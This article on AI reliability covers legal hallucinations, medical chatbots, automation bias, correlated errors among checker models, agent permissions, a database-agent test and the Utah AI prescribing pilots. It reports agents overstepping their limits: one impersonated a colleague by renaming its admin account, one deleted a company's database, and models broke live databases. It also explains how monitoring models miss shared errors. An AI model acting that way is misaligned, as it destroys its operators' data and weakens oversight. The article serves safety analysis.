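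Specialised legal research tools try to prevent hallucinations by searching a database of real decisions and writing answers from the results, but they still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten independent questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one faulty answer (1 − 0.83^10). The article's figures are the best available, but they describe older tools, and current ones may be considerably better.

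A search also can't prevent every kind of error. The tool may find a real decision but describe it wrongly, for example by reporting the losing side's argument as the court's ruling. Someone has to read the decision to catch this, because checking that the case exists would not reveal it.

### Who notices the mistake, and can anyone undo it?

An invented citation in a court filing goes to people who know how to check it and often have a strong reason to. The other side's lawyers want to discredit the argument, and the judge may need to read the cited case before ruling. Either can search for it in a legal database within minutes, so the mistake may come to light as soon as the other side prepares its reply.

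Courts can usually repair much of the damage from an invented citation. They can disregard it, let the lawyer correct the document or make the lawyer pay the other side's costs. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. But the client may have paid for useless work. New York judge Linda Kevins warned in January that such errors also waste the court's time and may harm the reputations of judges whose names appear on invented opinions. The damage is worse if nobody checks the citation and the court relies on it in its decision, although an appeal might still correct that.

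Patients who ask a chatbot for advice at home are often the only people who see the answer. They can't look up whether their chest pain is an emergency, and even the doctors in the triage studies disagreed about one of the cases. If the answer is wrong, they may find out only when they get worse, which in ketoacidosis can happen within hours. Hospital treatment may still save them but can't always reverse the harm from the delay. If they recover, they may never learn that the advice was dangerous.

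A clinician's tool is closer to the legal case because a trained person sees the recommendation before it affects the patient. That protection is only partial, as the 67 harmful recommendations in the Kenyan notes show.

AI mistakes are also easier to count in law than in medicine. Courts identify false citations in their decisions, so Charlotin can count them. When someone stays at home on a chatbot's advice and falls seriously ill, the hospital may not know that a chatbot was involved. The 2,184 legal cases are therefore not evidence that AI makes more mistakes in law.

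### Why examination scores predict so little

Bean and colleagues checked whether an exam would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. But in several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, while its human users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

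An exam question already contains the relevant facts, because a doctor has collected them. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that licensing scores therefore measure recall on structured questions, not safe reasoning with a patient who gives only some of those facts. For example, a model can correctly identify a sudden headache as dangerous but fail to check how a patient's headache began.

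Simulated patients don't solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its results also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard.

A better examination score might not have helped much. Working alone, the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Perfect knowledge would have raised that rate by about five percentage points, while the conversation and the participants' final choices together lowered it by at least 60.

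Law has a similar problem with a different cause. A law exam tests whether candidates can apply legal rules to a set of facts, and a wrong answer loses a few marks. In a court filing, one invented case can lead to a fine, however good the rest of the argument is. If each of 20 citations has a 99% chance of being genuine, independently of the others, the chance that the filing contains at least one invented case is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). To predict how often lawyers will be penalized, a test would have to measure both the share of documents with no false citations and how often lawyers check the citations before filing.

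## Can human review and technical limits catch the failures?

Human reviewers catch many AI mistakes, but they miss more when the system is usually right. Technical limits, such as blocking an agent from deleting data, work the same way every time, but each stops only certain failures and makes the system less useful. Checking output with another model helps less than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes.

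### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who used decision-support software.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of doctors who had learned about this risk. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

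Three doctors then marked the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians with flawed advice listed the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

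These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. Everyone had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists with different levels of experience 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when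 the suggested rating was wrong.

AI advice can still make doctors more accurate overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI tool's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

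The physicians were much more likely to give up a right answer when a source seemed to support the tool's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the tool, but in only eight of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the cases with misleading sources may have been harder. But the results suggest that a reviewer can read the sources, as instructed, and become more confident in a wrong answer.

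### Why attention falls when errors are rare

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system carefully enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey that traces both to how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks will reasonably spend less time watching the one that rarely goes wrong.

Human reviewers may miss failures even if they try harder. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies showing that people cannot stay attentive for hours while they wait for rare, unpredictable events, and that operators of very reliable systems underestimate the chance of failure. In an experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the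 task by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over.

Coding agents create the same problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people each supervise an agent through six short programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

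Two of the other tasks produced code that visibly failed the checks. When a hidden defect came straight after such a failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This would suggest that alertness fades very quickly, but the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

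After the first three tasks, the participants learned which of their solutions had been wrong. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% afterward. Practice may explain some of this increase, but the result is a good reason for companies to audit a sample of approved work and tell reviewers what they missed.

A third of the tasks in this study had a hidden defect, so participants encountered one every few minutes. Someone reviewing the work of a much better agent might not encounter one for weeks.

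### Fewer errors per use, but more in total

If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves, part of the improvement is lost. Growing use can then outweigh the rest. The number of errors that get past review is

errors that get through = uses × error rate × (1 − share caught)

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Early system | Improved system |
| --- | --- | --- |
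| Uses | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Errors | 200 | 400 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 160 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 240 |

The improved system makes a tenth as many errors per use, but six times as many errors reach customers. Use has grown twentyfold, so the number reaching customers would have doubled from 40 to 80 even if reviewers still caught 80% of errors. Because reviewers now catch a smaller share, the number is three times higher still, at 240.

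Reviewers catch 160 errors in both cases, but they find one in about every 63 reviews at first and one in every 1,250 later. They probably read the 1,249th correct answer in a row less carefully than the 62nd. The drop in the catch rate from 80% to 40% is a guess, because no study has measured how far it falls over this range.

When a system improves, fewer errors get through in total if use grows by a smaller factor than the rate of uncaught errors per use falls. In the example, that rate falls from 0.4% to 0.12%, a factor of 3.3, so the total would have fallen if use had stayed below about 33,000. Total harm also depends on how severe the errors are. If the improved system's errors were on average less than a sixth as harmful as the earlier system's, it would do less harm even at 200,000 uses.

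It also matters who would otherwise have done the work. If people would have done the extra 190,000 jobs, the 200 errors the AI system adds replace the errors those people would have let through. The total then falls if people would have let through errors in more than about 0.1% of those jobs, and a hospital might well find that they would. If nobody would have done the work, the 200 errors are purely additional, and the question is whether the work is worth them.

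### Limits on what the system can do

Permissions are the most direct limit, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

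An ordinary account would have prevented the renaming, though not the message to the wrong person. But an agent with narrow permissions gets stuck whenever a task needs something its owner didn't foresee. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior employee's but restricting its access like that of an untrusted program. They also want software that the agent cannot override to enforce the restrictions. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was given written rules, but its token allowed it to do far more than the task required.

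Fixed rules for destructive commands are useful when an agent needs broad access. A separate program checks each command before it runs and blocks deletions or holds them for a person to approve. This works for commands that someone thought to include in the rules. It would probably miss a tool that empties a database as a side effect of comparing two versions of it. The rules also delay legitimate clean-up work, and a person who has to approve 50 harmless deletions a day will soon approve them without looking.

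Making an agent's actions reversible lets it work freely while giving people time to notice mistakes. A company can keep deleted files for 48 hours, or hold outgoing emails as drafts for an hour. Keeping the files takes little storage, but delaying emails could make an agent useless for urgent messages. Reversibility doesn't help once a payment has cleared or confidential data has leaked.

Undoing an agent's steps is often not enough to fix a failure. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents and estimated that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. For example, an agent that loses its record of a payment may pay twice. The researchers used Claude to classify the failures, so the counts may not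 be exact.

Backups protect against permanent data loss, whatever the cause, if the agent can't reach them and someone has tested them by restoring the data. They barely restrict the agent and mainly require storage and staff time. But the service may still be down for hours, and a company that makes one backup a day can lose a day's bookings.

An agent can also rehearse a change on a copy of the live system. This catches commands that fail, freeze the system or delete more than intended, but it misses problems that depend on something the copy lacks. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), a test of AI agents on databases, gives the example of deleting a table, which takes milliseconds on a copy with 128 rows but can hold up a backup server when the real table is five terabytes. A realistic copy is expensive to maintain, and rehearsing makes every change take longer. Some actions, such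 as emailing customers, can't be rehearsed at all, because a copy of the customer list won't show how customers will react.

Finally, the system can abstain and pass the task to a person. This can prevent any kind of error, but only if the system is less confident in the cases it would get wrong, which is what discrimination measures. Suppose an agent would get 50 of 1,000 requests wrong, and hands its 100 least confident cases to staff. Those 100 would include all 50 errors if discrimination were perfect, but only about five if there were none. In both cases, staff would handle a tenth of the requests.

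Good discrimination would also help staff stay alert, because half of the cases that reached them would be ones the agent would have got wrong.

Agents often continue when they should stop. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The researchers conclude that a separate judge that read this evidence could have helped in many cases.

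### Does a second model catch what the first one misses?

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. In between, the result depends on the correlation between their misses, ρ:

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each checker misses.

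| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The two middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. These three were right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

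Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three strong models this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A second strong checker can still be worthwhile, since it cuts misses from 10% to 6%. But a company that expected 1% would let through six times as many errors as it planned for.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the strong models' shared errors, because adjusting for how hard weaker models found each question barely changed the correlation on the main dataset. Faulty labels might explain some of these errors. When models are right more than 90% of the time, a few wrong labels are enough to make them appear to fail together.

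*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

A majority vote among models can fail when many of them make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong usually agreed with one another and could outvote those that were right.

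Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. Comparing a vote with the best single model is also a little unfair, since a company may not know in advance which model will be best.

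Using a different model as the reviewer helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that repeat reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. Hossain and colleagues found very little correlation between strong models and small open-weight ones. But the weaker models made more mistakes, and a vote that included them was slightly less accurate than a vote among the three strong models alone (91.5% versus 93.3%).

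Any checker needs to be tested on the kinds of mistakes made by the model it supervises. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors but miss that model's errors. Planting artificial bugs in a program would therefore be a poor test of an AI code reviewer.

A person may check a model's work more independently than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that this independence makes even a mediocre AI checker valuable to a person. If a researcher catches 80% of hazards, the AI catches 60%, and their misses are independent, only 8% get past both (0.2 × 0.4).

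Automation bias undermines that condition, because a person who sees the model's answer first tends to repeat its errors. Physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Asking reviewers to answer first would keep the two judgments more independent, but it would mean doing most of the work twice. The AI tool in the Kenyan clinics avoided some of this duplication by commenting on notes clinicians were already writing.

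### Separating duties in a database test

PostgresAI's test, published in November 2026, combined several of these safeguards. The company sells such a system, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It gave leading models maintenance tasks on live databases that ran on two servers and were also handling other work. A valid command can be dangerous in these conditions. For example, if a change to a table has to wait for a slow report to finish, every new request for that table queues behind the change.

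Models that acted alone caused measurable harm 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score, but in all five attempts at one task, it violated an implied requirement that the database must not restart. Three of those attempts broke the live database. Running the task again would not have helped, because the model made the same mistake each time.

PostgresAI then divided the work into three roles. An "Analyst" model proposes a change. An ordinary program, the "Actor", rehearses the change on a copy of the database and is the only part that can alter the live one. An "Auditor", a separate model, examines the results of the rehearsal and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back. PostgresAI put the models' earlier changes through this process, which blocked 12 of the 13 harmful ones and approved 377 of the 378 others.

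That is a large reduction in harm for very little lost work, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. PostgresAI replayed old changes and describes the test as "in-sample", meaning that it did not set aside fresh cases for testing. Even on fresh cases, blocking 12 out of 13 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 64%. The 378 changes also include some that PostgresAI could not classify as safe or harmful, so approving them may not have been correct.

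Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, which speed up searches, because the main server wasn't using them. The second server was using them, but checks limited to the main server missed the damage. As a reviewer, GLM-5.3 approved a change that could lock a large table after seeing a fast, successful rehearsal on a small one, while Claude Haiku 5.5 reacted to meaningless fluctuations in the measurements and blocked almost everything. A company that replaced one Auditor with another could therefore get a very different system.

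PostgresAI wants one engineer to oversee 1,000 databases. In its test, one harmful change got through in 391 proposals. At that rate, if each of the 1,000 databases had one proposed change a day, two or three harmful changes would get through daily. Routine maintenance should be much safer than the test's tasks, which were designed to expose mistakes, but the engineer would still have to find the rare harmful change among hundreds of approved ones.

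## How reliable must a system be before it is deployed?

How reliable a system must be depends mainly on how much harm its failures could do. An agent that drafts emails for someone to edit can be useful if most drafts are good, while an agent that issues refunds unsupervised may need to succeed more than 99% of the time. For the most severe harms, the required success rate is so high that no practical number of tests could confirm it.

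Suppose each success is worth B and each failure costs C. If a system succeeds with probability p and nobody reviews its work, then

average gain per use = pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive only if

p > C / (B + C)

If an agent saves a company $20 whenever it handles a request correctly, and each mistake costs $2,000, it has to succeed more than 99% of the time to save money overall. At a 98% success rate, it would lose the company about $20 per request on average.

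| Cost of a failure | Success rate needed if a success is worth $20 |
| --- | --- |
| $20 | 50% |
| $200 | 90.9% |
| $2,000 | 99.0% |
| $20,000 | 99.9% |
| $2,000,000 | 99.999% |

Kalai and colleagues' proposal to deduct points for wrong answers rests on the same calculation.

The threshold applies to each kind of request separately. An agent that succeeds on 97% of all requests falls short, but its success rate might be 99.5% on the simplest four-fifths and 87% on the rest. If the company can tell the two kinds apart, it could leave the simple requests to the agent and give the others to its staff.

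### When the average is a poor guide

A few rare disasters can account for most of the average cost of a failure. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $50 each and the other one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,050, so an agent whose successes are worth $20 each needs a success rate above 98% to break even. But a company that had seen 100 failures would have a 90% chance of having seen only $50 ones. In that case, it would estimate the average cost at $50 and conclude that a 72% success rate was enough.

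A correct estimate of average profit can be a poor guide to deployment if one failure could ruin the company. Suppose an agent earns $20 per job, and one job in 100,000 causes a loss of $1 million. The average gain is $10 per job. But at 10,000 jobs a year, the company has about a 10% chance of such a loss each year and a 63% chance over ten years. If the loss bankrupts the company, it can't earn the money back on later jobs.

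Such a company might instead cap the chance of ruin at one in 1,000 per year. With 10,000 jobs a year, that allows one ruinous failure in ten million jobs. Removing the agent's ability to cause such a loss would be a much easier way to meet this limit than making the agent more careful.

The calculation also goes wrong when failures harm people other than the deployer. A company that sells medical advice earns money from every customer, but a patient who follows bad advice may suffer most of the harm. Unless the law makes the company pay for that harm, its estimate of C will be too low.

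### Assisting a person or replacing one

Human review lowers the required success rate if the reviewer catches enough mistakes. Suppose review costs R per use and catches a share r of the failures, and that a failure costs nothing more once someone has caught it. The system is then worth using if

p > ((1 − r)C + R) / (B + (1 − r)C)

With the same $20 and $2,000, a reviewer who costs $5 per use and catches 90% of failures lowers the threshold from 99% to about 93%. A reviewer who catches half lowers it only to 98.5%, and one who catches none raises it to 99.3%, because the company pays for the review and gets no protection. Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so a company should measure the share its own staff catch, r, before relying on them.

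Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues centered their advice to the US government on the distinction between assisting and replacing people. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), they argue that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers check the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person.

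Agents that act alone in critical infrastructure will probably need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to one estimate. By the cost formula, those rates are appropriate when a failure costs roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times what a success is worth, a ratio that seems reasonable for a power grid.

They also wrote in March 2026 that no current agent came close to these rates, and that none was likely to reach them within a few years without research aimed specifically at reliability. The evidence supports this well for the broad, difficult tasks they tested, but an agent with one narrow job could do much better.

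### How many clean trials does a claim need?

If a system fails with probability f on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is usually taken to be the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 100 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, which is the 95% upper bound. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

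| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

A good system can fail a reliability test through bad luck. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, a system that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Testers should therefore plan for more trials than the minimum.

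The trials also have to resemble real use. Running 30 tasks 100 times each produces 3,000 results, but they are weak evidence of how the system will handle requests unlike those 30. If the checker misses half of all failures, then n trials with no recorded failures put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 6/n instead of 3/n.

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Developers also have to renew the evidence when the system changes, and they may be able to run a test of 30,000 trials once but not after every update.

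Tests can also miss problems that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access with new tests and monitoring.

A gradual release limits the damage from such surprises, and the company can use the bound to decide how fast to expand. After n uses without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so another m uses could cause roughly 3m/n serious failures on average. If the company doubles the total number of uses at each stage, m equals n, and the expected number of serious failures in the next stage is at most about three. If it increases the total tenfold, m equals 9n, and the expected number could be 27.

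### One failure in a billion flight hours

The US aviation regulator's target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model of bounded risk. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Aviation engineers instead infer an aircraft's reliability from the reliability of its parts. They can measure how often a pump or a sensor fails because those failures are common enough to observe. They then work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic and add backups until those combinations are rare enough. If an aircraft has three independent control channels, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour once in a billion hours.

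This argument assumes that the channels fail independently. If 1% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, the aircraft loses control about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often. Engineers therefore look for shared causes, such as a common power supply, and sometimes have separate teams build the backup differently.

Aircraft software doesn't wear out the way a pump does, so engineers don't usually give it a failure rate of its own. For the most critical software, they must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test the code's decisions thoroughly. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report incidents and the manufacturer corrects the causes.

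Pan and colleagues want AI developers to adapt these methods. A team would list the ways its system could fail, what would cause each failure and how anyone would notice. It would speed up testing by using unusually difficult inputs and deliberately introducing faults. It would then set out the evidence in a written "reliability case".

Engineers can't trace a requirement through a language model as they can through flight software, because no particular part of the model corresponds to a rule such as "never delete customer data". They can trace it through the ordinary software around the model, such as a block on deletions. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful deletion in one session in 1,000, the block fails one time in 1,000, and restoring a backup fails one time in 100. If those failures are independent, the company permanently loses data once in 100 million sessions on average. PocketOS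 had no block on deletions when an agent deleted its database.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, the health startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that adults pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

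For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system referred to a clinician. To move from one stage to the next, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

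These are the company's terms as ABC News reports them, and other accounts differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. Physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients and can stop a dangerous one before it reaches the patient, so those cases provide little evidence about how safe the system is without review. If the 500 include those 100, only 400 patients will have received unreviewed prescriptions, and the rate of serious harm from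 unsupervised prescribing could be as high as 0.75%.

Agreement with physicians is also hard to measure precisely at first. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Nor does this rate directly measure errors, since doctors may reasonably prefer different creams or agree with a prescription that is wrong.

Nolla also has evidence from outside the pilot. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If 10,000 representative cases had produced no dangerous recommendations, the upper bound on the rate of such recommendations would be 0.03%. But clinicians may have disagreed with the system in up to one real case in 25, and the agreement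 rate doesn't measure how serious those disagreements were.

These numbers are probably good enough for ordinary mistakes. A patient who gets an ineffective cream loses a little money and a few weeks, so even a failure rate of several per cent could be acceptable. Rare serious errors, such as mistaking a skin cancer for acne, are the greater concern, and 500 patients are too few to rule them out.

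Sampling may not catch such errors quickly. If the system treats 1,000 patients in a month and makes five serious mistakes, a random sample of 10% of cases has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^5). Reviewing every side effect helps, but a missed cancer may cause no complaint for months.

Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, points to a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. These problems are a good reason to accept some uncertainty about a low-risk treatment for patients who would otherwise get none.

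The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company, Nolla, from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output, and states that the agreement is not an endorsement by the state. But the waiver doesn't cover federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

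An earlier Utah pilot involves more dangerous drugs. Doctronic's AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 medicines, including treatments for diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If no patient were seriously harmed, those samples would give upper bounds of 1.2% and 0.3% on the rate of serious harm. The larger sample makes sense, but a 0.3% bound still allows for serious harm to one patient in 333, and a mistake with a diabetes drug can be far more harmful than one with an acne cream.

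In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would fall short of Nolla's 95% target. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second physician approved it raises the figure to 97%, but this gives each renewal two chances to pass.

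In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state about the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Boyd told KSL that the state included board members in planning Nolla's pilot.

### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for this. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and wrote that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Department of War on making the systems more reliable,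 but it had not accepted.

Anthropic also refused to support mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, an objection that greater reliability wouldn't remove.

According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit the use of its models "for any lawful purpose". Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". The Pentagon could demand this permission without believing that current models are ready to choose targets, because it wanted to decide for itself whether they are. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department, but argued that Anthropic should not knowingly supply a product that puts soldiers and civilians at risk.

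Amodei's statement doesn't include a failure rate at which the company would change its position, and a useful rate would be hard to verify. To show that a weapon chooses a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks, the military would need about 3,000 trials in realistic conditions without an error. An enemy would then try to create different conditions, for example by disguising vehicles, which would make the earlier trials weaker evidence.

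After the refusal, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September. The vote was 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a national-security risk.

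Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the secretary denied it the legally required notice and chance to respond. It also points out that the ruling conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The case concerns the government's power over its suppliers, so even a final ruling would not settle whether the models are reliable enough for weapons.

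### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will set reliability requirements for many civilian AI systems, but it does not apply to purely military ones. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used to choose job applicants, assess creditworthiness and prioritise emergency patients. It would usually not cover a coding agent that maintains an ordinary company's database.

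Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans can help with this. Developers must also guard against attacks, such as attempts to corrupt the training data.

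If a system continues to learn after its release, developers must prevent the system's biased output from distorting what it learns next. A separate article, on human oversight, requires developers to enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum success rate. The "appropriate" level depends on the system's purpose, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. This flexibility is sensible because a single figure could not suit both recruitment software and emergency triage. But a developer could report high average accuracy without revealing whether the system gives the same applicant the same answer twice, or whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

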